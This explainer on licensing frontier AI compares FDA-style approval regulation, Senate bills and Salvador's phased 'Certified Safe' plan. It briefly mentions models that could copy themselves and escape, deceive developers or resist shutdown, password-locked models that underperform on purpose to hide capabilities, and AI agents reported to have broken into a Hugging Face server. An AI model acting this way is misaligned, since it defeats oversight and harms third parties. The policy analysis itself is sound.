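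A firm's size also affects how often the regulator wrongly approves its products. When testing is short, the regulator suspects that a firm with high testing costs has skipped a second test to save money, so it refuses more of that firm's products and makes fewer wrongful approvals. When testing is long, the regulator takes such a firm's willingness to keep paying as a sign of confidence and approves more of its products, including more bad ones. Large firms usually test more cheaply, so after long testing their products should produce fewer wrongful approvals than those of small firms. Carpenter and Ting checked their model's predictions against about 25 years of FDA decisions on new drugs and found consistent support for this one under the conditions the model specifies.

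Carpenter and Ting did not test the predictions about wrongful refusals. Most drugs that other countries approve eventually win approval in the United States, which leaves too few cases to analyze, and if every country wrongly refused a drug, there would be almost no evidence of what it could have done. The same imbalance affects public debate. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, an FDA epidemiologist suggested that it had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Critics of the agency cite an estimate that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call that estimate plausible but note that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication. An AI regulator would likewise see the harm from models it approved but miss most of the losses from those it stopped.

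### Confidence, withdrawal and liability

Approval can also help the developer by reassuring its customers. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) ask whether safety regulation affects consumers' initial confidence in a product as well as its quality. They wrote after the legal scholar Elizabeth Warren and others proposed safety regulation for financial products.

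Suppose a hospital will accept at most a 1% chance that a model is unsafe. It wouldn't buy the untested model in the worked example, which carries a 10% chance, but it would buy one with three passes, which carries a chance of about 0.35%. A strict regulator would therefore make possible a sale that the developer couldn't have made by vouching for itself. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff assume that the experiments are observable and unbiased and that nobody can anticipate the results. If buyers suspect that developers choose the tests or report only the good scores, they learn little from the regulator's approval.

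A government can also act after release, by withdrawing a product or making the firm pay for harm. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) analyzes approval, withdrawal and liability together. In the worked example, withdrawal and liability can each replace part of the testing. If withdrawal could prevent half of the damage from an unsafe model, reducing it from 99 to 49.5, two passes would be enough. The regulator still needs three passes for a model that nobody can withdraw.

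Liability raises the developer's own threshold for release. A developer that pays for half of the harm wants odds of 49.5 to 1 and needs two passes before it will release. Without a regulator, it would want three only if a court charged it for more than about 91% of the harm. That is a lot to expect when victims may be hard to identify and the damage may exceed the firm's assets. Liability could still be useful alongside a license, since a developer with more at stake has less reason to submit a weak model.

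### Dealing with the same regulator again and again

A developer that plans to release many models has another reason to behave well. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company earns more from its newest products than from its older ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. Those approvals are more likely and come sooner if the regulator thinks well of the company. Carpenter (2024) calls this "long-range interaction" in an earlier draft of the argument, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, and notes that most of the mathematical models leave it out.

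Suppose a developer could gain 1 unit by hiding a failed test but, if the regulator found out, would lose 0.2 units on each of its next ten models because of slower reviews. It would lose 2 units in total if caught, so hiding the failure is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below one half. A developer with just one more model to submit would lose only 0.2 units and would hide the failure even if it were certain to get caught. The incentive to report a failed test is therefore weakest for a firm that is close to bankruptcy or that expects a single release to decide the race with its competitors.

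*Protection without Capture* is one of the few models with repeated applications, which it examines from the agency's side. With each application, the agency learns about the firm as well as the product. As its uncertainty falls, it gains less by waiting, so it approves familiar firms' products faster. It may even approve a product from a familiar firm with a somewhat below-average safety record sooner than an identical one from a firm it has never dealt with. Carpenter cites a 1995 General Accounting Office study that found shorter review times for companies that submitted more drugs. He stresses that familiar firms can have this advantage without any corruption, in an agency that applies the same rule to every firm.

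Frontier developers replace their models often and earn much of their money from recent ones, so they should have the same incentive as drug companies to stay on good terms with the regulator. Firms the regulator already knows would probably have an advantage in AI too, and newcomers would wait longer for reasons unrelated to the safety of their models.

### The conditions for approval regulation to work

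The models assume that the regulator knows what it is judging, sees the tests and can stop a firm that ignores it. Carpenter and Ezell examine whether frontier AI meets these conditions, which they group under scope, observability and enforceability.

Scope concerns what and whom the law covers. A drug regulator judges an identifiable molecule, while developers and their customers can keep modifying an AI model after review. The regulated firms also need to be easy to identify and supervise. Drug companies and banks have compliance departments that produce records for the regulator and explain the firm to it, partly because regulation made them do so. The AI industry has less of this compliance capacity. The company that puts a model into a product also may not have built it, and may lack the information and expertise to test the model properly.

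For observability, the regulator needs tests that measure the danger, and it needs to know that the firm ran them honestly. Drug reviewers can rely on decades of research into known harms such as liver damage, whereas AI evaluators have no settled list of what could go wrong. A drug company can't easily conceal a clinical trial, which involves hospitals, outside statisticians and registration with the FDA, but an AI developer can run an evaluation on its own computers and tell nobody. In the worked example, a developer that secretly takes the test up to three times and reports only a pass could get a pass for 66% of its unsafe models instead of 30%. A reported pass would then raise the odds that a model is safe from 9 to 1 to only about 14 to 1.

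Close supervision takes many people. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022 and that bank regulators see hundreds or thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter. Carpenter and Ezell found nothing comparable for frontier developers, who were often reluctant to share information about their models.

Enforceability is the power to detect and stop unlicensed activity. In medicine, insurers help with enforcement because they generally pay only for recognized products from recognized providers. AI has no similar check. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that enforcement would be easier with a small number of large firms, and that developers who fail to report might be detected by the huge amount of computing power that frontier training needs. Unlicensed work abroad would remain a problem.

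They see two obstacles as the most serious. One is enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development and release. The other, perhaps more important, is that drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks, while AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. This second obstacle undermines the worked example, which assumed the regulator knew that unsafe models pass 30% of the time. Without such a figure, nobody can calculate how many passes are enough.

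Even so, Carpenter and Ezell ask readers not to treat the poor fit as "an impossibility result". Drug regulation itself created some of the conditions that make drug approval workable. The law defined the investigational drug as something to regulate, and requiring its registration helped make trials visible. AI laws that require only registration and reports could help create similar conditions, because regulators would learn which definitions and tests hold up. But the drug system took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks might occur while regulators were still learning.

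## Who has proposed licensing frontier AI, and what would each proposal require?

Legal scholars were proposing an FDA for algorithms by 2017, and the idea reached Congress in 2023. Since then, senators and one advocacy group have written at least six proposals detailed enough to compare. Two became Senate bills, but neither has become law. Three of the six would require developers to pass a single checkpoint before release. Only the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act would require separate permission at several points. None of the six would clearly require developers to try a model on a small group of users before a larger one.

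### Early calls for an FDA for algorithms

Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) argued that the complex drugs the FDA reviews resemble "black-box algorithms". "AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials" (2019), by Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell, aimed to protect people's "cognitive autonomy" and the political health of society, according to the AI Now Institute, which quotes both articles. Its concern was apparently more with systems that influence opinion than with weapons. It proposed an agency with the FDA's legal authority and the technical knowledge of ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet domain names. Since most code needs little supervision, it also called for defined triggers for review, much as the FDA treats medicines more strictly than nutritional supplements.

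In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would audit the results. Gary Marcus, who testified at the same hearing, also wanted a review before release, modeled on the FDA's.

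Altman's plan had the main parts of approval regulation: a required test, a standard to meet and an agency that could refuse approval. Its weakness was that it used capability as the trigger, and a developer can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained and tested it. Most later proposals instead used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Developers can estimate how much computation a model will need before they start training it.

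Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed the idea and predicted it would lead to "technological stagnation".

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, released the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit these companies.

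The framework requires a developer to have a testing program, but it doesn't say what the tests must show or that the oversight body would examine each new model. Its license looks more like a license to operate a bank than the approval of a drug. It is also the version most exposed to "check-box certification", a danger the AI Now Institute sees in FDA-style schemes, because a company could have every required program in place and still release a dangerous model.

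The framework specifies no deadline for decisions and no fines. It relies on enforcement by the oversight body and on lawsuits by people harmed by AI systems. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). The bill that he and Hawley introduced two years later included no licensing requirement.

### The Center for AI Policy's permits

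The most demanding proposal came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, which published model legislation called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024. The act would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with powers over hardware, permits and emergencies (Center for AI Policy, 2024). The blogger thezvi went through the act section by section in *RTFB*.

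By his account, the act would sort AI systems into levels of concern. A system whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) would at first face no restrictions. Above that threshold, the developer would have to register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any specified benchmark, the developer would have to stop training and report it. The system would then count as "high-concern", as would any system with capabilities at or very near the frontier.

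High-concern systems would need four permits, one each for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and deployment. To get a training permit, a developer would describe the capabilities it expected, explain why they were safe and say what it would do if its predictions proved wrong. To get a deployment permit, it would have to provide evidence that the model was "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions, and plans to monitor it and shut it down. The agency would also consider whether the model could spread on its own or help someone build a biological weapon.

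A deployment permit would cover only the final version of a model and a specified set of users. If the developer substantially changed either, it would have to apply again. This rule comes closer to the phases of a drug trial than anything else in the six documents, because an agency could approve a model for researchers first and ask for new evidence before it reached the public. But nothing in thezvi's account suggests that a developer would have to start with a limited group of users before applying for general release.

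Three randomly chosen officials, called "AI Judges", would decide each application within 60 days. They could attach conditions or ask for revisions, and the applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts. The act allows for the possibility that the agency might lack the staff to meet the deadline. Developers can't proceed without a permit, so a late decision would presumably leave them waiting, as drug companies have had to since 1962.

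The judges would score applications against rubrics, and the act leaves the passing standard to the agency. thezvi supports most of the act's aims but worries that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved. He also dislikes that the score includes the applicant's reputation, which could help insiders or hurt people the government disliked. The first worry matches Henry and Ottaviani's finding that a regulator gets better results by committing to a standard before the research begins. The act would require the agency to publish its rubrics, but the agency could keep so much discretion that publishing them would commit it to little.

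Someone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years, while someone who never applied would face at most one year. thezvi objects that this rewards people for not applying. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute criticized the whole scheme as an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", a term for government bans on speech before it is made public.

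No member of Congress had sponsored the act when it came out. A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow systems with limited applications. An independent auditor would have to certify a model's safeguards. A federal office would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The announcement mentions no permit for training. A threshold in dollars may be easier to avoid than one in FLOP, because a company has some choice about which salaries, failed runs and data purchases it counts as training costs.

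### The Romney framework and the bill that followed

A week after the Center for AI Policy's first act, four senators (Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King) sent a letter to Senate colleagues (2024) with a framework for licensing frontier models. The framework addressed only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those four fields. The senators took the 10²⁶ threshold from President Biden's executive order.

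Under the proposal in the senators' letter, developers would notify a federal body before training a model and obtain a license before releasing it. Licenses would be tiered by risk, so a low-risk model might be approved for open-source release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or some restricted form of public release. The senators left open whether the licensing body should be an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. They specified no deadline or penalties and called the letter an attempt to start a dialogue.

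These tiers would limit how widely a developer could share a model, but they aren't phases. The framework doesn't include a process for approving wider release of a model licensed for vetted customers, or require anyone to collect evidence from those customers in the meantime. A legislator could turn the tiers into phases fairly easily by adding that process and an evidence requirement.

That December, the same senators and Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that dropped both the license and the tiers. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an under secretary. A developer could release a covered model unless the under secretary prohibited it.

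The office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it and submit the results, just as a drug company runs its own trials. The evaluation would test whether a model raised the risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats above a baseline, which the bill defines as what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. A new model could look dangerous even if it added nothing to what people could already do with its competitors. This baseline seems right for the first few models, but it would become harder to defend once equally capable ones were freely available.

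The office could not demand tests for any other kind of risk. If a model deceived its developer or resisted being shut down, the office would have no grounds to stop it unless the behavior also created one of the listed risks. Senator Maggie Hassan's office presented the bill as dealing only with threats to national security, and that limit probably made the bill easier for Republicans to support.

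After receiving a developer's notice, the under secretary could choose to begin a review and would have 90 days to finish it. If the review found that the developer hadn't done enough to reduce the listed risks, the under secretary could prohibit release and would have to explain why. The developer could then request another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model could lead to up to 10 years in prison, and other violations could lead to penalties of up to $1 million a day.

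If the office did nothing, the developer could go ahead. The 1938 drug law worked similarly, but it made companies wait 60 days first. The 2024 bill has no explicit waiting period, though it lets the Secretary set timelines by regulation, and its drafters presumably expected developers to hold a model back during the review. As written, however, the bill would let a developer file its test results and publish the model's weights the same day, which would make a later prohibition useless.

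Romney and his colleagues introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without becoming law.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would order the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its purpose. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies such a system, so a company that adapted another firm's open-weight model could be covered.

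No one could deploy a covered system without taking part in the program. The department could demand the system's code, training data and weights. Government red teams would try to match the skill of sophisticated attackers, and some of the testing would be classified. This would let officials examine a model much more closely than the 2024 bill, under which the developer ran the tests. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

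But the bill doesn't authorize the department to withhold permission because of what the tests find. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, and the developer could lawfully release even a model that had performed terribly. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't specify how much testing must be done before a developer counts as participating. If the department asked for nothing, a developer would apparently meet its obligations by being willing to cooperate.

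The bill therefore falls outside Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation. It fits better with their suggestion that regulators could start with registration and reports and learn from them which tests work. Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including standards and "licensing requirements" based on the program's results. The department would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

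The bill's definitions might make it hard for the department to produce useful numbers. The department is supposed to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control. The bill defines loss of control to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that would include both an agent that disabled its own shutdown mechanism and a chatbot that ignored a request to keep its answer short.

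According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Senate had taken no action as of June 2026 beyond referring the bill to the Commerce Committee.

### The proposals compared

In the table, "silence" means that the regulator takes no decision on a model.

| Proposal | What triggers coverage | What needs permission | Evidence required | Who decides, and by when | Effect of silence | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
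| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models; high-risk uses | Developing such models | Programs for testing, risk management, data governance and incident reports | Independent body; no deadline | Not stated | Agency enforcement and private lawsuits; no amounts | Framework only |
| Center for AI Policy act, 2024 | 10²⁴ FLOP for monthly tests; dangerous or frontier capabilities for permits | Hardware, training, holding weights, deployment | Safety plans and test evidence, scored on rubrics | Three officials; 60 days | Developer presumably waits | 10–25 years in prison for the worst violations | Model bill; no sponsor at launch |
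| Romney framework, 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations, and general-purpose or meant for a listed dangerous field | Release; notice before training | Evaluation of safeguards against four threats | Federal body to be chosen; no deadline | Developer waits | None stated | Led to the December 2024 bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | As above, and available to US users | Nothing in advance; the office may prohibit release | Developer's results on a government-designed evaluation | Under secretary in the Commerce Department; 90 days | Release is lawful | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day | Expired |
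| Responsible AI Act, 2025 | General-purpose models; at least $1 billion spent on training | Release | Certificate from an independent auditor | New federal office; no deadline announced | Developer waits | Civil liability; no amounts announced | Model bill |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Release, which requires only participation in federal tests | Code, data and weights on request; no pass mark | No decision on individual models | Release is lawful if the developer cooperates | At least $1 million a day | In committee, June 2026 |

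The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act would require approval at several stages. The Romney framework, the 2024 bill and the Responsible AI Act would each require it once, before release. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would license the company, and the Risk Evaluation Act would require a test but not approval. A phased system modeled on drug trials would also set in advance how many people could use a model at each stage and what the developer had to learn from them. Scholars have drafted such systems, but none of these proposals includes one.

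The Senate proposals also became weaker over time. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to require a license, but by 2025 they wanted data for a future decision about licensing. The Romney group moved from a license to a power to object within 90 days. Neither change got a bill passed, so supporters of licensing gained little from the concessions. The stronger versions might have attracted even less support, but no vote tested this.

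Both Senate bills would also make the compute threshold hard to change. The 2024 bill would have the Commerce Department recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. Under the 2025 bill, the Energy Department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, the regulator could not cover those models until Congress acted.

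### Licensing returns to the debate in 2026

State legislators have mostly chosen milder rules that are closer to disclosure than to licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, citing California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act, and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 also starts from state laws. The company wants Congress to write state measures such as S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. It appeared alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from Representatives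 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

A stronger demand came from more than 60 allies of President Trump, who wrote to him in May 2026 in favor of testing and approval before release (Fortune, 2026). The Fortune article argues that this approach has "the wrong target", because it judges how a developer builds a system and how the system performs on tests instead of what happens once people use it. That criticism is fair for a single approval decision, but it applies less to a phased license, which would use evidence from limited release to decide on wider release.

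In early October Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, compared AI with drugs on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. He said companies can't release a new drug until they convince the FDA, which takes about $1 billion worth of work. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". The Financial Express reports that he had joined a closed-door briefing for Congress the week before, and that more than 1,000 AI leaders and workers had signed a letter asking the government to regulate the pace of development.

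Hinton's comparison puts the burden of proof on the company, but it doesn't specify most of the details in the table above, including which models would need approval and what would count as proof. In November he went a little further and called for an international authority modeled on drug control, according to Libnanews' *AI*, which relied on Lebanese press reports of a British interview. Companies would submit evidence comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible harms. The FDA makes a similar comparison, but the two Senate bills don't require one. Under the 2024 bill, approval would depend only on whether the developer had reduced the listed risks enough, so even great medical value wouldn't count in a model's favor.

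The Financial Express connects Hinton's call with an incident earlier in 2026, when AI agents working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Requiring approval before release might not have prevented this, because both Senate bills define deployment as giving people outside the developer's custody access to a system, and those agents were working for OpenAI itself. The 2025 bill would still have required OpenAI to take part in federal testing, but it would not have let the Energy Department order OpenAI to stop the work.

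Some ideas under discussion by November do address internal use. Ben Lorica, who writes the newsletter Gradient Flow and describes himself as cautious about new regulation, surveyed them in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). One would require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. Another would require three to nine months of public deployment before a developer could use a model for its own research. That would reverse the order of a drug trial by exposing the public first, and Lorica doubts that public use would reveal what a model might do with access to a company's training systems. He considers short delays to complete safety tests a reasonable compromise. He thinks the proposals he surveyed may struggle to become law, but that some could become litmus tests in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.

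### What polls show about public support

As early as January 2022, 52% of respondents to a poll supported a regulator that would approve "certain AI systems" in advance, "akin to the FDA". Anderljung and colleagues cite the poll in a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute.

That wording is the scholars' summary of the question, so it doesn't show how much the pollster told respondents about costs or delays. The poll was also taken ten months before ChatGPT was released, so people who wanted approval for "certain" systems may have been thinking of self-driving cars or medical software. Their answers are weak evidence of whether they would accept a wait of several months for a new chatbot. Pollsters would learn more by naming the product, giving the likely delay and asking whether the government should be able to refuse approval.

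## How would a frontier model pass through licensing in stages?

The most detailed plan for licensing a frontier model in stages is *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which a Harvard undergraduate wrote with funding from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. It divides work on a model into five phases, and the developer can't begin the next phase until a regulator approves certain documents. The regulator is a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in the Energy Department, though Salvador thinks another department or a new agency would work equally well.

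The plan draws mainly on type certification, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for approving a new airplane design. Salvador argues that airplanes and frontier models develop in similar ways. In both, engineers settle on a design, spend heavily for a few months to produce something they can test, and test it before the public uses it. He takes some principles of clinical trials from the FDA, along with wide powers of inspection and monitoring after sale. He also writes that the FDA must approve each phase of a drug's trials, but this overstates its role. A sponsor has to wait only before the first phase. The formal gate at the end of each phase is an FAA practice.

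| Phase | What happens | Document at the gate | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Informal talks about the design | Report of planned computation | Whether the process applies |
| Before training | A board examines plans and forecasts | Training Authorization | Whether training may start |
| Training | The agency monitors training while both sides plan the tests | Certification Basis and Project-Specific Certification Plan, with the finished model | Whether the requirements and tests are sufficient |
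| Showing and finding of compliance | The developer runs the tests and the agency checks them | Model Deployment Card and Instructions for Continued Safety | Whether the developer may release the model, and to whom |
| After deployment | Repeat tests, incident reports, inspections | None | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate |

Suppose a developer plans a general-purpose model called Osprey that will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The developer wants to offer it to the public on a website and to other companies through an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. Osprey and its test scores are invented to illustrate Salvador's procedure.

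### From first plans to permission to train

During ideation, the developer and the agency talk informally about which features they expect to be able to prove safe, and start working out a timetable. The phase ends when the developer reports how much computation it intends to use. Osprey is over the limit of 10²⁶ operations, so it enters the process. Most AI projects would fall far below the limit and have nothing more to do with the agency. The agency could still call in a model just under the limit, or a smaller one with an unfamiliar design.

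The agency then sets up a board of independent machine-learning experts and its own senior staff. To get permission to train, the developer submits an application that describes Osprey's architecture, training data, intended uses, training schedule and safety measures. Every data center that will hold the model must be secure enough for the model's expected capabilities, because anyone who steals its parameters gains as much as if they had trained it. Salvador argues for requiring permission before training in large part because of this risk.

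The most original part of the application is a forecast of the model's test scores during training. Osprey's developer would have to predict, with a margin of error, how well each checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the model) will score, using the known relationship between computation and performance. It might predict that Osprey will solve 40 to 50% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training. If the agency can't verify the reasoning behind these numbers, it will probably refuse the application.

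The developer has some reason to forecast honestly, because it has to pay for unneeded security if it overestimates the model's abilities, and the board may interrupt training if it underestimates them. But Salvador would accept wide margins for very novel models, which would make those forecasts hard to get wrong. He also concedes that the forecasting method may miss abilities that appear suddenly, which a regulator would most want to know about in advance.

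### Writing the requirements during training

Once the board grants a Training Authorization, the developer can start training. Agency staff inspect the data centers and compare each checkpoint with the forecast. Suppose Osprey solves 70% of the hacking tasks at the halfway point instead of the forecast 40 to 50%. The developer would have to revise its later forecasts and, if the new ones were much higher, tighten security. The board could halt training in an extreme case, such as Salvador's example of a model that matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training and still has plenty of room to improve.

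Training a frontier model usually takes several months, and to save time, the agency and the developer use this period to write the documents that will govern the final tests. The agency takes the lead on the Certification Basis, which lists everything the developer must show before release. The developer takes the lead on the Project-Specific Certification Plan, which sets out the tests meant to demonstrate each item.

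The FAA's version of the first document is precise. For instance, after takeoff, a two-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs. The Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger plane, had 32 of them, including one about the stairs between its decks.

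Osprey's list would likewise combine standard rules with special conditions. Because the public will use Osprey, a standard rule might cap how often it gives harmful answers on a test for social bias. A model open only to its developer's trusted staff might face fewer such rules. If the checkpoints showed that Osprey would be able to browse the internet by itself, the agency might add a special condition that it obey the files listing which parts of a website are off limits to automated programs.

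Salvador doesn't attempt the full list, which he says would probably be longer than his whole report. He calls the difficulty of writing one perhaps the most threatening challenge to his plan, since nobody knows all the ways a frontier model could cause harm. He suggests that the first lists rely more on broad principles and that later ones become more specific as the agency learns. That is sensible for the agency, but broad principles would make it harder for a developer to tell whether its model will pass.

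This uncertainty is more expensive because Osprey's developer won't know all of the requirements until it has spent most of its training budget. In 2024, the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train. Henry and Ottaviani's argument for committing to a standard in advance applies here too. Standard rules in federal law would provide some of that commitment, but the developer would still learn the special conditions late, and those may matter most for a new kind of model.

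### Showing that the model complies

Once Osprey is finished, the developer runs the agreed tests. The developer must try to bring out the model's worst behavior with any technique users would have. For example, if customers will be able to train Osprey further on their own data, the testers must also train it further, because extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

Some requirements are too abstract for a single test. For these, the developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Salvador suggests a format from other safety-critical industries that breaks a claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. Osprey's developer might claim that the website won't help an amateur make a biological weapon. It could divide this into the claims that filters block dangerous questions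 and that the answers which get through are of little use, and support each with test results. The board would examine the logic as well as the results.

The agency would have full access to the model, including its parameters. It would watch some tests and repeat a sample of others without telling the developer beforehand which ones. Over the years it would also build a private collection of tests. These measures would bring the agency closer to the well-informed regulator that Carpenter and Ting's model supports. The agency would need specialized staff, but only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, according to a survey that Salvador cites. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, though an AI agency would have far fewer products to review.

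If Osprey fails a requirement, its developer can offer more evidence, or change the model and repeat a large share of the tests. It can also ask to release the same model in a more limited setting, which Salvador thinks developers may prefer. For example, it might give up the public website and sell access only to companies whose identity it has checked.

When the board is satisfied, the agency issues the Model Deployment Card, which states where and how the developer may offer Osprey. The card can also require outside monitoring or an emergency shutdown procedure. It resembles a drug label, except that any off-label deployment would be illegal.

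### After release

The Instructions for Continued Safety apply for as long as Osprey is in use. The developer and the agency periodically retest Osprey, because new techniques can make an old model more capable. The developer reports accidents and near misses, and tells the agency when it retrains the model to fix a fault. It can usually keep Osprey on the market during repairs, though a significant change would mean repeating some of the tests. The certificate does not need regular renewal, but the agency can suspend or revoke it after an inspection.

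Salvador assesses 13 challenges to his plan and grades five as "deep", meaning that approval regulation will need much more work to overcome them. One is that a developer might follow every step and then use a different model. It could have Osprey certified and quietly offer customers an altered version. It could also copy Osprey the day training ends and let its own engineers use the copy for months without permission. Researchers have shown that a model can perform below its ability unless the user enters a password, so a dishonest developer could give the agency the real Osprey and still hide what it can do.

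Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, fitting 11 million of them with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It misled regulators about the discrepancies until an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told the regulators. Salvador therefore wants legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and technical methods for checking which model a developer is running. The repeated dealings that Carpenter and Ezell describe should also discourage fraud.

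### The computation that triggers the process

Osprey entered the process only because its developer planned to train it with more than 10²⁶ operations. Salvador took this threshold from President Biden's executive order, as Romney and his colleagues did. Training computation is easy to estimate in advance and tends to rise with risk. Salvador calls the number tentative and thinks a higher one might be enough.

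In August 2024 no existing model reached the threshold. The largest was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with on the order of 10²⁵ operations, about a tenth of the threshold. But the computation used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year since 2017, a rate that produces a tenfold increase in about 20 months. If that trend continued, the largest models should have started to cross the threshold by about early 2026.

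A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate with time. Salvador cites estimates that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, by August 2026 a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model of August 2024 with about an eighth of the computation, without having to notify the agency. Such gains can come quickly. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a common test.

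Cheaper hardware, by contrast, lets more developers afford 10²⁶ operations. Salvador warns that the cost of training a model with the capabilities the threshold implies could fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. He writes that the agency would be regulating anyone with a few chips unless it raised its threshold.

That conclusion mixes up the two effects. Most of the predicted savings come from better algorithms, and a developer that uses them needs fewer operations, so its model drops below the threshold. The cost of 10²⁶ operations falls only as fast as hardware improves. He cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would cut the cost from $150 million to around $38 million by 2028. Some well-funded startups could afford that, but hobbyists couldn't. The agency would have to deal with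 hobbyists only if it lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms. The greater danger of leaving the threshold alone is that capable models would fall below it.

Salvador would let the agency move the threshold, which only Congress could do under the two Senate bills. He also suggests several thresholds, with simple reports for smaller models and the full process for the largest. Either change would help, though the agency would still need a way to find out that a smaller model had become dangerous.

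A developer might also lie about how much computation it plans to use. Salvador considers this one of the easier problems, because few data centers can handle such a project. Before it was revoked, the executive order required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would need just under 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Salvador supports making cloud companies verify their customers' identities, to stop developers from splitting a project among several providers. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a registry of advanced chips, which regulators would update whenever the chips changed hands.

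### Trials with a limited number of users

If the board approves Osprey for the public, everyone can have access at once. The first four phases of *Certified Safe* follow the model's development, whereas the phases of a drug trial gradually increase the number of people exposed. A board could approve a model for a small group first and ask for results before allowing wider access, but the process doesn't require this.

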